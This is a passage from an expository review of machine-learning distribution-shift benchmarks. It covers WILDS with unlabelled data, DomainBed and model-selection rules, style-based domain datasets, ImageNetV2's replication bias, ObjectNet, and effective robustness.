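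Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, give a more general reason why penalizing differences between domains can hurt. They consider an objective that rewards features for information about the label and penalizes them for information about the domain, over all pairs of training domains. Each added domain creates new pairs, and no pair can reduce the penalty, so the objective's best achievable value never rises. If the features must be exactly alike across domains for each label, adding domains can't increase their information about the label either. But losing information about the training labels is not always bad, since a model should ignore some cues, such as stain colour, at a new hospital. Their experiment with a fixed training budget is better evidence, because test accuracy first rose and then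 fell as they added training domains.

### Choosing a model without the test domain

Koh and colleagues choose a model's settings on a separate out-of-distribution (OOD) validation set. Its domains, such as a fourth hospital or 32 other cameras, appear in neither the training set nor the test set.

Models can also be chosen using held-out data from the training domains (ID validation). On Camelyon17, ERM models chosen this way had 98.7% accuracy at the training hospitals and 65.8% at the test hospital, a gap of 33 points. Models chosen on the OOD validation set had 93.2% and 70.3%, a gap of 23 points. On iWildCam the test score was 29.8 with ID validation and 31.0 with OOD validation, and on Amazon and Py150 the choice made no difference. Most of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. ID validation had given better results in experiments on DomainBed, a collection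 with fewer and more dissimilar domains.

An OOD validation set helps in choosing a method for other new domains only if those domains resemble it. At Camelyon17's validation hospital, CORAL and IRM both averaged 86.2% accuracy, Group DRO 85.5% and ERM 84.9%. At the test hospital the order was reversed, with ERM first and CORAL last. The validation differences are so small that they may be due to chance, but a developer who relied on them would have chosen one of the two worst methods at the test hospital. For both CORAL and IRM, the smallest penalty weight tried also performed best in validation.

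### Unlabelled data

Inputs are often easier to collect than labels. Hospitals store slides that no pathologist has annotated, and satellites photograph every country. WILDS 2.0 therefore adds 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the ten datasets. It leaves out Py150, because code completion data always come with their labels, and RxRx1, because unlabelled images are not usually available for that task.

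The unlabelled examples can come from the training domains, the validation domains, the test domains or extra domains with no labels. Sagawa and colleagues chose sources that an application would plausibly have. For Camelyon17, they provide 600,030 unlabelled squares from the test hospital, separate from those used for scoring. For iWildCam, they provide 819,120 photographs from 3,215 extra cameras, but none from the test cameras.

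Two counts in their overview differ from those of Koh and colleagues, although the labelled data did not change. It lists 141,696 labelled images for FMoW instead of 523,846, and 3,920 Amazon users instead of 2,586. The smaller FMoW count is consistent with their statement that the unlabelled images expand the dataset 3.5 times.

They tested three families of methods:

- **Aligning features.** CORAL now compares the labelled training data with the unlabelled data. DANN (domain-adversarial neural networks) trains a second classifier to tell the two apart from their features and penalizes features that let it succeed.
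- **Self-training.** The model labels the unlabelled examples itself and then trains on its own answers. Pseudo-Label updates these answers continually. FixMatch does too, and trains the model to give the same answer for a strongly altered copy of an image as for a lightly altered one. Noisy Student first trains a "teacher" to completion, lets it label the data, and then trains a "student" on the result.
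- **Pretraining without labels.** SwAV learns to place differently altered copies of an image in the same cluster, before ordinary training begins. For text, the model learns to fill in masked words.

On images, they also added data augmentation, which trains the model on randomly altered copies, to every method including ERM. They tuned each method separately on each dataset, in more than 600 experiments. These are the OOD scores for the three image classification datasets:

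| Method | iWildCam | Camelyon17 | FMoW |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM without augmentation | 30.6 | 70.8 | 33.7 |
| ERM | 32.2 | 82.0 | 34.8 |
| CORAL | 27.9 | 77.9 | 34.1 |
| DANN | 31.9 | 68.4 | 34.6 |
| Pseudo-Label | 30.3 | 67.7 | 33.7 |
| FixMatch | 31.0 | 71.0 | 32.1 |
| Noisy Student | 32.1 | 86.7 | 37.8 |
| SwAV | 29.0 | 91.4 | 36.3 |
| ERM with true labels for the extra data | 44.0 | – | 58.7 |

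Augmentation without unlabelled data raised ERM's accuracy on Camelyon17 by 11 points. One of the augmentations changes the image's colours, which imitates differences in staining. SwAV, which also uses unlabelled data from the test hospital, brought accuracy there to 91.4%, close to its 92.3% on the training hospitals, and reduced the standard deviation between runs to 2.0 points. Unlabelled data from a new hospital can therefore nearly close the accuracy gap, at least where the hospitals differ mainly in colour.

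Elsewhere the gains were small or absent. Noisy Student added 3 points on FMoW, where training ERM on true labels for the same images added 24. On iWildCam no method beat ERM, perhaps because the unlabelled photographs came from neither the training cameras nor the test cameras. Every method scored below ERM on PovertyMap, GlobalWheat and OGB-MolPCBA, and about the same or slightly worse on the two text datasets. Faulty code probably doesn't explain these results, since all the methods except CORAL beat ERM on a standard shift from photographs to sketches. The successful methods depend on augmentation, and there are no equally good ways to alter a molecule or a sentence without changing its label.

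### Scores in 2025 and 2026

New training methods followed the first WILDS results, and by July 2021 one of them, Fish, had the top leaderboard entries on several datasets. According to Stanford AI Lab, Fish tries to match the gradients (the directions in which the model's settings should change) of different domains. More recent papers mostly report scores under their own set-ups, so their results are hard to compare even when they leave out large pretrained models.

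*Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) reports 96.7% accuracy on Camelyon17 for DCCL, a contrastive method, which trains a network to give similar features to examples that belong together. This is higher than the 2021 baseline's ID accuracy. But the paper uses a pretrained ResNet-50, with which plain ERM already reaches 88.7%. The 2021 baseline, whose OOD accuracy was 70.3%, used a DenseNet-121 trained from scratch, as the leaderboard's track for general-purpose algorithms requires. The change of set-up therefore accounts for up to 18 points of the improvement, and DCCL for 8.

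Model-based domain generalization (MBDG), which dates from 2021 or earlier, shows a similar contrast between datasets. It learns how images change from one domain to another and trains the classifier to ignore those changes. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), it beats the best baselines by more than 20 points on Camelyon17 but by only about one on FMoW. A learned transformation can probably imitate a change in tissue stain far more easily than the changes in satellite images between years and regions.

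iWildCam has hardly moved. In the same set-up as above, DCCL has a macro F1 of 32.7, against 31.3 for ERM, and the 2021 baseline had 31.0. The score of 47.0 on familiar cameras is still 14 points away. Initial weights complicate comparisons here too. Koh and colleagues start from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, whereas *Learning domain-invariant features through channel-level sparsification for Out-Of Distribution Generalization* (2026) trains its ResNet-50 from scratch.

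The measured gain also depends on the metric. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) compares its reweighting method, LADDER, with versions that have one component changed. On iWildCam, the full method raised test accuracy by 2.5 points (interval 0.5 to 4.5), while macro F1, the official metric, changed by −0.4 points (−1.7 to 0.5). Reporting only accuracy would suggest progress that does not help ecologists interested in rare species. On FMoW, the full method gained 0.8 points in the worst region (−0.1 to 1.9). Both this gain and MBDG's one point are far smaller than the 16 points that ERM lost under the shift in 2021.

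## Domains made from image styles: PACS, Office-Home, DomainNet and DomainBed

WILDS takes its domains from records of where and when people collected the data. Researchers in domain generalization also rely on mostly older image collections. In most of these, a domain is a style, such as photograph, painting, cartoon or sketch, and the task is to recognize the object whatever the style.

### Building the datasets

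PACS has four domains: photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch. Li, Yang and colleagues introduced it in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (2017) because they found existing benchmarks too easy. One of these, VLCS, combines photographs from four earlier collections (Pascal VOC 2007, LabelMe, Caltech101 and SUN09), whose creators chose and framed their pictures differently. A network trained on three of these collections and tested on the fourth lost 10.0% on average compared with training and testing within one collection, while the loss on PACS was 20.2%.

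Li and colleagues built PACS from seven classes that several sources had in common: dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person. The paintings and cartoons come from Google Images. The sketches come from two research collections, TU-Berlin and Sketchy, and the photographs from three sources. *Fuse and Attend* (2022) lists 1,670 photographs, 2,048 paintings, 2,344 cartoons and 3,929 sketches.

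Venkateswara, Eusebio and colleagues (2017) introduced Office-Home, which covers 65 kinds of everyday object, in *Deep Hashing Network for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*. They downloaded art and ordinary photographs from sites such as DeviantArt and Flickr, clip art from clip-art sites and product pictures from Amazon, then filtered the images by hand. Some classes have very few images, as few as 15 in the art domain.

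DomainNet is far larger, with 345 classes in six domains. *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2018) introduced it as the largest dataset for domain adaptation, where a method may also use unlabelled images from the test domain.

TerraIncognita consists of photographs from twenty camera traps, which Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) collected for *Recognition in Terra Incognita*. They found that classifiers did poorly at locations missing from the training data. According to *WildIng* (2026), the cameras were in the southwestern United States and the dataset has 16 classes. Many of the images are dark or blurred, or show an animal too close to the lens. Most domain generalization papers use a reduced version with four locations and ten classes.

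| Dataset | Domains | Classes | Images | Domains differ in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Photo, art painting, cartoon, sketch | 7 | 9,991 | Style |
| Office-Home | Art, clip art, product, real-world | 65 | 15,588 | Style |
| DomainNet | Clip art, infographic, painting, quick drawing, real, sketch | 345 | 586,575 | Style |
| VLCS | Caltech101, LabelMe, SUN09, Pascal VOC 2007 | 5 | 10,729 | Source collection |
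| TerraIncognita | Four camera locations | 10 | 24,788 | Place |
| NICO++ (public part) | Autumn, dim, grass, outdoor, rock, water | 60 | 88,866 | Surroundings |

Style labels are not consistent across datasets. Office-Home's art domain contains both sketches and paintings, which are separate domains in PACS. Office-Home's product and real-world domains both contain photographs, and differ mainly in whether the object has a background.

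### Leaving one domain out, step by step

With only four to six domains, a single fixed test domain would raise the same problem as the one test hospital in Camelyon17, so researchers give each domain a turn. On PACS, with the sketches as the first test domain, the procedure is as follows:

1. Set aside all 3,929 sketches.
2. Split each of the other three domains at random into 80% for training and 20% for validation. This gives about 4,850 training images and 1,210 validation images.
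3. Train on the pooled training images, several times with different settings.
4. Choose one of the trained models by a fixed rule.
5. Measure its accuracy on the sketches.
6. Repeat with the paintings, the cartoons and the photographs as the test domain, and average the four accuracies.

With ERM and a ResNet-50, the accuracies are 88.1% on paintings, 77.9% on cartoons, 97.8% on photographs and 79.1% on sketches, for an average of 85.7%. This average weights each domain equally. Weighting each image equally would lower it to 83.8%, because the sketches are numerous and hard.

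The single average also hides what each test measures. Training on art and testing on photographs is the easiest case, and Li and colleagues point out that it is also the least useful because photographs are abundant.

### DomainBed and the choice of a model

WILDS reserves separate domains for choosing a model's settings, but these datasets have too few domains to do the same, which makes the choice harder.

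Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, found that some papers used untested rules of thumb for this choice and others did not describe their rule at all. Some results might therefore have come from tuning on the test domain. They argue that a method without a selection rule is incomplete, because choosing settings requires an assumption about how the test domain relates to the training domains, just as fitting the model does. Their software, DomainBed, implements three rules:

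- **Training-domain validation.** This is the ID validation that Koh and colleagues also tried, with the validation images of all training domains pooled. It assumes that the test domain resembles the training domains.
- **Leave-one-domain-out validation.** With sketches as the test domain, train three models for each setting, each without one of the other three domains, and score each on the domain it did not see. Choose the setting with the best average and retrain on all three domains. This assumes that the test domain is a further draw from the same population of domains. It also costs more, and the models it compares have seen fewer domains than the final one.
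- **Test-domain validation (the "oracle").** Choose the model with the highest accuracy on a validation set from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider this a valid way to benchmark, since it uses data that a developer would not have. They allow each method 20 looks at the test domain and report the results separately.

Colored MNIST shows how much the model-selection rule can matter. In this synthetic dataset of handwritten digits, colour predicts a digit's label better than shape does in two of the three domains, but the relation between colour and label is reversed in the third. When the third domain is the test domain, a model that relies on colour scores highest on validation images from the training domains but classifies only about 10% of test images correctly. Averaged over the three test domains, IRM scored 51.8% and ERM 52.0% under training-domain validation, compared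 with 70.2% and 58.5% under test-domain validation. A paper that used test-domain validation without saying so could therefore report that IRM gains about 12 points over ERM, although the gain disappears under a rule that a developer could follow in practice.

### What DomainBed found

The first release of DomainBed combined seven datasets: the first five in the table above, Colored MNIST, and Rotated MNIST, whose domains are rotation angles. It compared nine algorithms, five of which (ERM, Group DRO, IRM, CORAL and DANN) also appear in the WILDS experiments. The other four are C-DANN, a version of DANN that matches features class by class; MMD, which matches features by another measure of distance; Mixup, which trains on blends of images from different domains; and MLDG, which uses meta-learning to practise generalizing from some training domains to others.

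Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave every algorithm 20 random settings for each test domain and repeated the whole study three times, which meant training 45,900 networks. For the five datasets of natural images they started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and used data augmentation throughout. These are the average test accuracies under training-domain validation, with ERM's oracle score for comparison:

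| Dataset | ERM | Best of the other eight | ERM, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 52.0 | 52.0 (Group DRO) | 58.5 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 | 98.1 (four methods) | 98.1 |
| VLCS | 77.4 | 78.7 (DANN) | 77.8 |
| PACS | 85.7 | 86.0 (CORAL) | 87.1 |
| Office-Home | 67.5 | 69.0 (Mixup) | 67.1 |
| TerraIncognita | 47.2 | 49.3 (MMD) | 52.7 |
| DomainNet | 41.2 | 41.8 (CORAL, MLDG) | 41.6 |
| Average | 67.0 | 67.2 (CORAL) | 68.9 |

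No method beat ERM's average by more than a point under any of the three selection rules. Even the small leads in the table are inflated, because the best of eight noisy scores tends to be high by chance. On TerraIncognita, choosing the model with the oracle raised ERM's score by 5.5 points, more than any change of algorithm did. TerraIncognita is the dataset whose domains are real places, so better selection may help more there than better training.

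ERM also beat the best published results on the four datasets for which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz make the comparison, including PACS (previously 84.5%) and Office-Home (65.5%). Much of ERM's improvement came from the network. In 2017, Li and colleagues fine-tuned AlexNet, a much smaller network, with plain ERM and reached 67.1% on PACS, while their own method reached 69.2%. Three years later, ERM reached 85.7%. Larger networks, augmentation and tuning had therefore added nearly 19 points, compared with about two from Li and colleagues' method.

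Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz think some competing methods might outperform ERM if given the same care, and that 20 random hyperparameter settings may be too few for methods with many hyperparameters. Researchers still propose new competitors to ERM. Nguyen and colleagues report gains on DomainBed's datasets with a mixture-of-experts method that matches features only within groups of similar domains.

### Pretrained weights and the test domain

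The good ERM scores may partly reflect the networks' earlier training on the labelled photographs in ImageNet. When photographs are the test domain, the model has in effect already seen labelled examples from a very similar domain.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, measured how much this matters by training a ResNet-50 in two ways. Linear probing trains only the last layer on the training domains and keeps the ImageNet weights in the rest, while fine-tuning trains the whole network. They also computed the Fréchet Inception Distance, a measure of how much two sets of images differ, between each test domain and ImageNet.

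| Test domain | Distance from ImageNet | Linear probing | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home, real-world | 57 | 79.7 | 75.7 |
| Office-Home, art | 62 | 64.0 | 61.1 |
| Office-Home, product | 78 | 77.7 | 73.9 |
| Office-Home, clip art | 92 | 50.3 | 51.1 |
| PACS, art painting | 128 | 71.8 | 86.1 |
| PACS, cartoon | 149 | 53.8 | 80.4 |
| PACS, sketch | 210 | 45.9 | 77.1 |

On the domains closest to ImageNet, accuracy depends mainly on pretraining, and learning more from the training domains lowered it. Across Office-Home, linear probing beat fine-tuning by 2.4 points, a larger gain than any of DomainBed's eight special methods achieved on that dataset. A method could therefore rank higher simply by preserving the pretrained weights better. This problem affects the sketch and cartoon domains of PACS much less.

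Yu and colleagues recommend training from scratch or starting from self-supervised weights, which are learned from unlabeled images. With one such set of weights, fine-tuning beat linear probing on Office-Home, 57.3% to 43.4%, reversing the earlier order. They take this as a sign of less leakage, but linear probing also does badly whenever the pretrained features are weak, so weak features could also explain the reversal. Their argument is also about comparing algorithms. A developer who wants a working classifier has every reason to use ImageNet weights, so the ordinary scores are the relevant ones for that purpose.

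Their second recommendation is to score each trained model on several test domains at once, since settings tuned to one domain are less likely to suit several. On three of the domains in NICO++, a dataset that varies objects' surroundings, oracle model selection raised accuracy by 1.26 points with one test domain and by 0.72 points with three.

### Are the domains really far apart?

Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, question whether the domains differ enough to test today's models. They used a spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process, a network that also estimates how unfamiliar an input is, to score how far each domain is from every other. Domains from the same benchmark clustered strongly, and they call the domains "not well-separated". Because the web-scale training data of large pretrained models probably also includes these styles, they conclude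 that the benchmarks are too easy for such models.

Li and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite result in 2017, when the features of an older network separated the PACS domains clearly and the VLCS domains hardly at all. The two findings are compatible because Li and colleagues compared PACS with VLCS, while Son and colleagues compared the domains of each benchmark with those of other benchmarks. Domains within a benchmark also share their classes, so PACS images may cluster partly because they show the same seven kinds of object. The clustering is therefore weak evidence that style shifts are small, and a model's loss of accuracy is a more direct measure.

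### The same question for video, sound and text

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, repeated DomainBed's exercise for models that combine several kinds of input. Their benchmark, MMDG-Bench, has six datasets in three areas:

- **Action recognition**, from video, sound and optical flow (the motion between frames). In EPIC-Kitchens the domains are three kitchens. In HAC they are humans, animals and cartoon figures.
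- **Fault diagnosis** in motors, from vibration and sound, under four operating conditions.
- **Sentiment analysis**, from video, sound and text. Three existing datasets each serve as a domain.

The comparison covered nine methods, including ERM, on 95 combinations of training and test domains, which required training 7,402 networks. All methods used the same data splits and training-domain validation. An "Oracle" model trained on the test domain gives an upper reference point.

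| Task | ERM | Best method | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC-Kitchens, video and sound | 59.8 | 64.9 (MBCD) | 71.1 |
| HAC, video and sound | 68.9 | 71.0 (MOOSA) | 92.8 |
| Fault diagnosis | 69.9 | 78.2 (MOOSA) | 99.9 |
| Sentiment analysis | 65.6 | 66.6 (MOOSA) | 75.2 |

Dong and colleagues conclude that specialized methods offer only marginal gains over ERM and that none is consistently best. MBCD, the best method on EPIC-Kitchens, came last on fault diagnosis, below ERM. Adding a third kind of input did not reliably improve results, and all methods performed much worse when an input was corrupted or missing.

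Their conclusion is somewhat harsher than their results justify. MOOSA, which trains the model on extra tasks such as predicting one kind of input from another, beat ERM's mean accuracy by 1 to 8 points in all ten comparisons with several training domains. In DomainBed's first release, the best method's average was 0.2 points above ERM's under the same selection rule. Still, the remaining gap to the Oracle on HAC and fault diagnosis is more than 20 points, so most of the loss from the shift remains.

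### How realistic are style shifts?

Few applications need a model that learns from photographs and then works on sketches it has never seen. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz raise this objection to the datasets in their own benchmark. They argue that anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would collect and label a few, and they suggest hospitals and cities as better domains. Training on photographs and testing on sketches is also unrealistic by the standard that Koh and colleagues apply in WILDS.

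Li and colleagues defend using image styles as domains by arguing that a particular style of art may have too few images to train on. For photographs, they say, one could in principle collect enough data to cover every camera and composition, which would make domain generalization unnecessary. This reasoning holds for rare styles, but it has weakened for sketches and cartoons in general, since DomainNet alone now supplies them in large numbers.

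The better defence of style datasets is that they make failures easier to interpret. A sketched dog is still a dog, so a change of style is a fairly clean covariate shift, and a researcher whose method fails on PACS knows roughly what caused the failure. In iWildCam, a new camera location changes several things at once, and any of them could be the cause. *SatoyamaCT* (2026), a camera-trap benchmark from Japanese agroforestry, calls the shift between locations an unavoidable practical problem and notes that no single dataset had yet allowed researchers to test region, camera placement, lighting and type of image separately.

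Even PACS does not isolate style completely, because its styles come from different collections, which also differ in framing and choice of subject, as those in VLCS do. Learning to ignore style also does not necessarily teach a method to ignore a new background. In DomainBed, CORAL had the highest accuracy on PACS but scored below ERM on TerraIncognita, although both differences were within about a point.

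## New test sets for ImageNet, and whether synthetic corruptions predict real shifts

WILDS and the style datasets come with their own training data. For ImageNet, which covers 1,000 object classes, a new test set is enough, because researchers have already published hundreds of models trained on it. Anyone who collects new images of the same classes can run these models on them and measure how much accuracy each one loses.

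### ImageNetV2: collecting the test set again

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, asked whether nearly a decade of tuning models on the same test images had inflated the published scores. To find out, they repeated the steps that produced the original test set:

1. Search the photo site Flickr with several queries per class, as the ImageNet team did, and keep only photographs uploaded in a similar period. Objects such as mobile phones look different in later pictures.
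2. Show the candidates, in grids of 48, to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers read a definition of the class and select every image that contains the object, whatever else is in the scene. Each grid also contains at least six original ImageNet images, three from the class in question and three from a similar one.
3. Show each grid to at least ten workers. The share of them who select an image is its selection frequency.
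4. Estimate how selection frequency is distributed among the original images of each class, and draw ten new images with the same distribution. If 40% of the original goldfish images have a frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new ones come from that range.
5. Check the result by hand and remove wrong labels.

The new test set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 images. Workers selected them slightly more often than the original images (0.73 against 0.71 on average), so they should have been about equally easy. Yet accuracy fell by 11% to 14%. These are some of the scores, in percent:

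| Model | Original test set | ImageNetV2 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors (older than deep networks) | 35.1 | 24.1 | 11.0 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
| PNASNet (best on the original set) | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |

With five guesses allowed per image, the best model's accuracy fell from 96% on the original test set to 90% on the new one. The drop equals about five years of progress, since the winners of the ImageNet competition scored 89% in 2013 and 93% in 2014.

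### Overfitting or harder images?

Recht and colleagues split the difference between the two error rates into three parts. Let S and S′ be the original and the new test set, D and D′ the distributions behind them, and L the error rate:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

The first part of the drop is overfitting to the test set, which makes a model look better on S than it is on D. The second is a distribution shift between the two collections. The third is sampling error, which is about one point with 10,000 images, far too little to explain the drop.

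Overfitting should leave a recognizable pattern. Newer models have more rounds of tuning on the original images behind them, so they should lose more on new ones. The data show no such pattern. Models kept almost the same ranking, and their scores lie close to a straight line:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11 \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 20.2$$

Each point gained on the original test set thus corresponded to 1.1 points on the new one. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes that Recht and colleagues also replicated, the slope was 1.69. The best model there lost only 2.9 points, while the oldest method lost 12.5. They acknowledge a gap in their argument, which is that the same pattern would appear if tuning had inflated every model's score by the same amount.

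Their own explanation is that the new images are slightly harder. To test how much the choice of images matters, they drew two more test sets from the same pool of candidates:

| How they chose the images | Average selection frequency | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original (ImageNetV2) | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| The ten most selected per class | 0.93 | +2.1 |

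All three sets contain correctly labelled Flickr photographs that most workers selected, but accuracy varies by 14 points between them. The weakest and strongest convolutional networks tested differ by the same amount, excluding AlexNet and a few models of similar accuracy. This is good evidence that test accuracy depends heavily on how the people who clean a dataset treat borderline images. It doesn't explain why models did so much worse on images that workers had selected as often as the original ones.

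### Noise in selection frequency

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traces most of the drop to the matching step. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of the share of people who would select an image. If 60% of people would select it, at least eight of ten workers will select it about 17% of the time.

Such errors cancel out when averaged over all images, but not when images are picked by their measured frequency. Engstrom and colleagues compare this with coins. Suppose that pile A contains rigged coins that always land heads, and pile B contains 10,000 fair ones. If every coin is flipped ten times, about ten of the fair coins will land heads each time. Their record matches that of the coins in A, but on later flips they land heads only half the time.

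Flickr search results are like pile B, because they contain many poor or ambiguous pictures, whereas the ImageNet team had already filtered its images. A Flickr image with a measured frequency of 0.75 has therefore more often had a lucky draw of workers than an ImageNet image with the same measurement. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate the effect with a simple model, in which beta distributions (flexible curves between 0 and 1) with parameters α and β describe the true frequencies s. If n workers see each image, the matched test set has the distribution

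$$p_{\text{V2}}(s) = \frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{ImageNet}}(s) + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{Flickr}}(s)$$

With α = β = 2 and ten workers, 29% of the matched set still follows the unfiltered Flickr distribution. This share falls to 9% with 40 workers and approaches zero as the number of workers goes to infinity.

To measure the real effect, Engstrom and colleagues showed each image from both test sets to 40 new workers, who selected original images 85.2% of the time and ImageNetV2 images 80.7% of the time. Both figures are higher than in 2019, probably because the new workers were screened and better paid. That should not have favored either set, because the workers could not tell which set an image came from. ImageNetV2's 2-point advantage had therefore become a 4.5-point deficit. The bias also appears in the 2019 data. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the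 matching with five workers per image instead of ten, the accuracy gap grew from 12 to 14 points.

They then estimated what accuracy on ImageNetV2 would be if its images had the same true selection frequencies as the original ones. Reweighting by the new measurements reduced the gap from 11.7 to 5.7 points. Because forty workers are still a finite sample, this estimate has some of the same bias. The jackknife, a standard correction, reduced the gap to 4.6 points. Fitting explicit curves to the true frequencies gave a gap of 3.6 points (± 1.5), or about 30% of the original drop.

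The last figure depends on the form of those curves, although it changed little when Engstrom and colleagues tried other forms. Two effects they didn't model could reduce it further. Some workers select more images of every kind than others do, which adds noise. The original images also had to satisfy workers at two different times, and the new ones only once.

Both teams agree that the new images are harder and that overfitting is not the main cause of the accuracy drop. They disagree about why the images are harder. The later analysis is convincing on this point because it predicted a lower selection frequency, which the new measurement then confirmed. The correction does weaken one part of the 2019 case against overfitting. It lowers the slope from 1.13 to 1.01 (± 0.09), so there is no longer a clear sign that better models lose less accuracy. A slope of one still contradicts growing overfitting,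 which would produce a slope below one.

ImageNetV2 is still a usable test of a mild shift towards harder images. It is a poor measure of how much accuracy models lose when a data collection is repeated exactly, because most of the accuracy drop comes from a flaw in how ImageNet's collection was repeated.

### ObjectNet: random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints

Most photographs show objects in their usual place and position. If nearly all chairs in the training data stand upright on a floor, a model can use the floor to recognize chairs. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues tried to remove such cues in *ObjectNet*, a 2019 test set. Mechanical Turk workers used a mobile app to photograph objects with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. The dataset has 50,000 images in 313 classes, 113 of them also in ImageNet. Models trained on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on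 other benchmarks.

ObjectNet deliberately has no training set. Its creators, quoted in TechTalks' *Why computer vision algorithms need new benchmarks* (2019), argue that collecting training and test data separately may avoid correlations that large models can exploit. The licence forbids tuning a model on the images. It also requires a one-pixel red border around any image posted on the web, presumably so that developers can recognize copies that end up in scraped training data.

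The size of the drop on ObjectNet is disputed. Borji argues in *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), and at greater length in *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021), that the test mixes two tasks. An ImageNet photograph usually shows one object from close by, whereas an ObjectNet photograph often shows a cluttered room with only one object labelled. If the label is "table", a model that names the lamp on the table gets no credit. Borji drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 images of the 113 classes shared with ImageNet and ran the models on the boxed regions alone.

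Accuracy on the boxes was 10 to 15 points higher than the published results. When he ran his own code on both the boxes and the full images, accuracy was 20 to 30 points higher on the boxes. His scores on the full images were lower than the published ones, possibly because he did not average predictions over altered copies of each image. For bananas, accuracy was 26.9% on the full image and 70.3% on the box. He calculates that adding 30 points to the best published result would still leave it at least 15 points below accuracy on ImageNet.

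He also found wrong labels, objects hidden by the hand holding them, pictures that people can hardly identify, and classes that are easy to confuse, such as envelope and letter. Barbu and colleagues report that people reach about 95% accuracy, but their participants named the objects present in a scene, which is easier than matching one particular label. The dataset is also biased, because it contains only indoor objects that many people own and can move, and that are not fragile, dangerous, very large or very small.

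The boxes only partly settle the matter, because a person drew them. An application that receives whole photographs has nobody to draw boxes for it, so the drop on the full image is the relevant one. The boxes give the better estimate for the narrower question of whether unusual views confuse a model.

Clutter alone probably doesn't explain ObjectNet's difficulty, because object detectors, which learn from cluttered scenes and find objects themselves, also score lower on it. Borji (2022), in *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection*, tested two detectors trained on COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. Average precision, which summarizes how well the predicted boxes match the true ones, fell from 51.2 on COCO to 23.9 on ObjectNet for one detector and from 49.1 to 20.3 for the other. But the two tests cover different classes (80 on COCO, 29 on ObjectNet), and only one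 object per ObjectNet image has a box, so some correct detections of other objects may count as errors.

### ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-C

To make ImageNet-A, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded photographs of 200 ImageNet classes from Flickr, iNaturalist and other sites, and kept only those that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Models weaker than a ResNet-50 score close to the 0.5% expected from guessing. Among stronger models, each additional percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A. The test is therefore hard mainly for ResNet-50 and weaker models.

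ImageNet-R contains renditions, such as sculptures and paintings, of 200 ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches. Both test the same kind of style shift as PACS, but with models trained on ImageNet's photographs.

ImageNet-C, by Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich (2019), is a synthetic benchmark that alters ImageNet's own test images with noise, blur, simulated snow, frost or fog, changes of brightness and contrast, or compression artefacts, each at several strengths. These images take very little effort to make, and their labels stay correct as long as the object is still visible, so it is useful to know whether a model that withstands the corruptions also does better on new photographs.

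### Effective robustness

Testing whether synthetic corruptions predict real shifts requires a measure of robustness that doesn't simply reward accurate models. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which one model scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% under a shift, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second model is slightly better under the shift, but its accuracy fell by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

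Their measure, effective robustness, is the accuracy under the shift minus the accuracy that one would expect from the model's standard score:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big)$$

The function β gives the expected accuracy. Taori and colleagues fit it to 78 ordinary models, which developers had trained on ImageNet without any special method for robustness. They fit a straight line after converting both accuracies to the logit scale:

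$$\text{logit}(\beta(x)) = a \cdot \text{logit}(x) + b, \qquad \text{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

The conversion stretches the ends of the scale and keeps predictions between 0% and 100%. Without it, the line for ImageNetV2 predicts −3.6% for a model that scores 15% on ImageNet.

Suppose a model scores 75% on ImageNet. The trend predicts 63% on ImageNetV2, but the model reaches 68%, so its effective robustness is 68 − 63 = 5 points. A second model scores 85% on ImageNet and 72% on ImageNetV2, where the trend predicts 74%. It is more accurate than the first model on both test sets, but its effective robustness is −2 points.

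Effective robustness can be positive even if a method isn't worth using, since the method may have lowered accuracy on both test sets, but more on the standard one. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure relative robustness, which is the accuracy under the shift with the method minus the accuracy without it. A useful method improves both effective and relative robustness.

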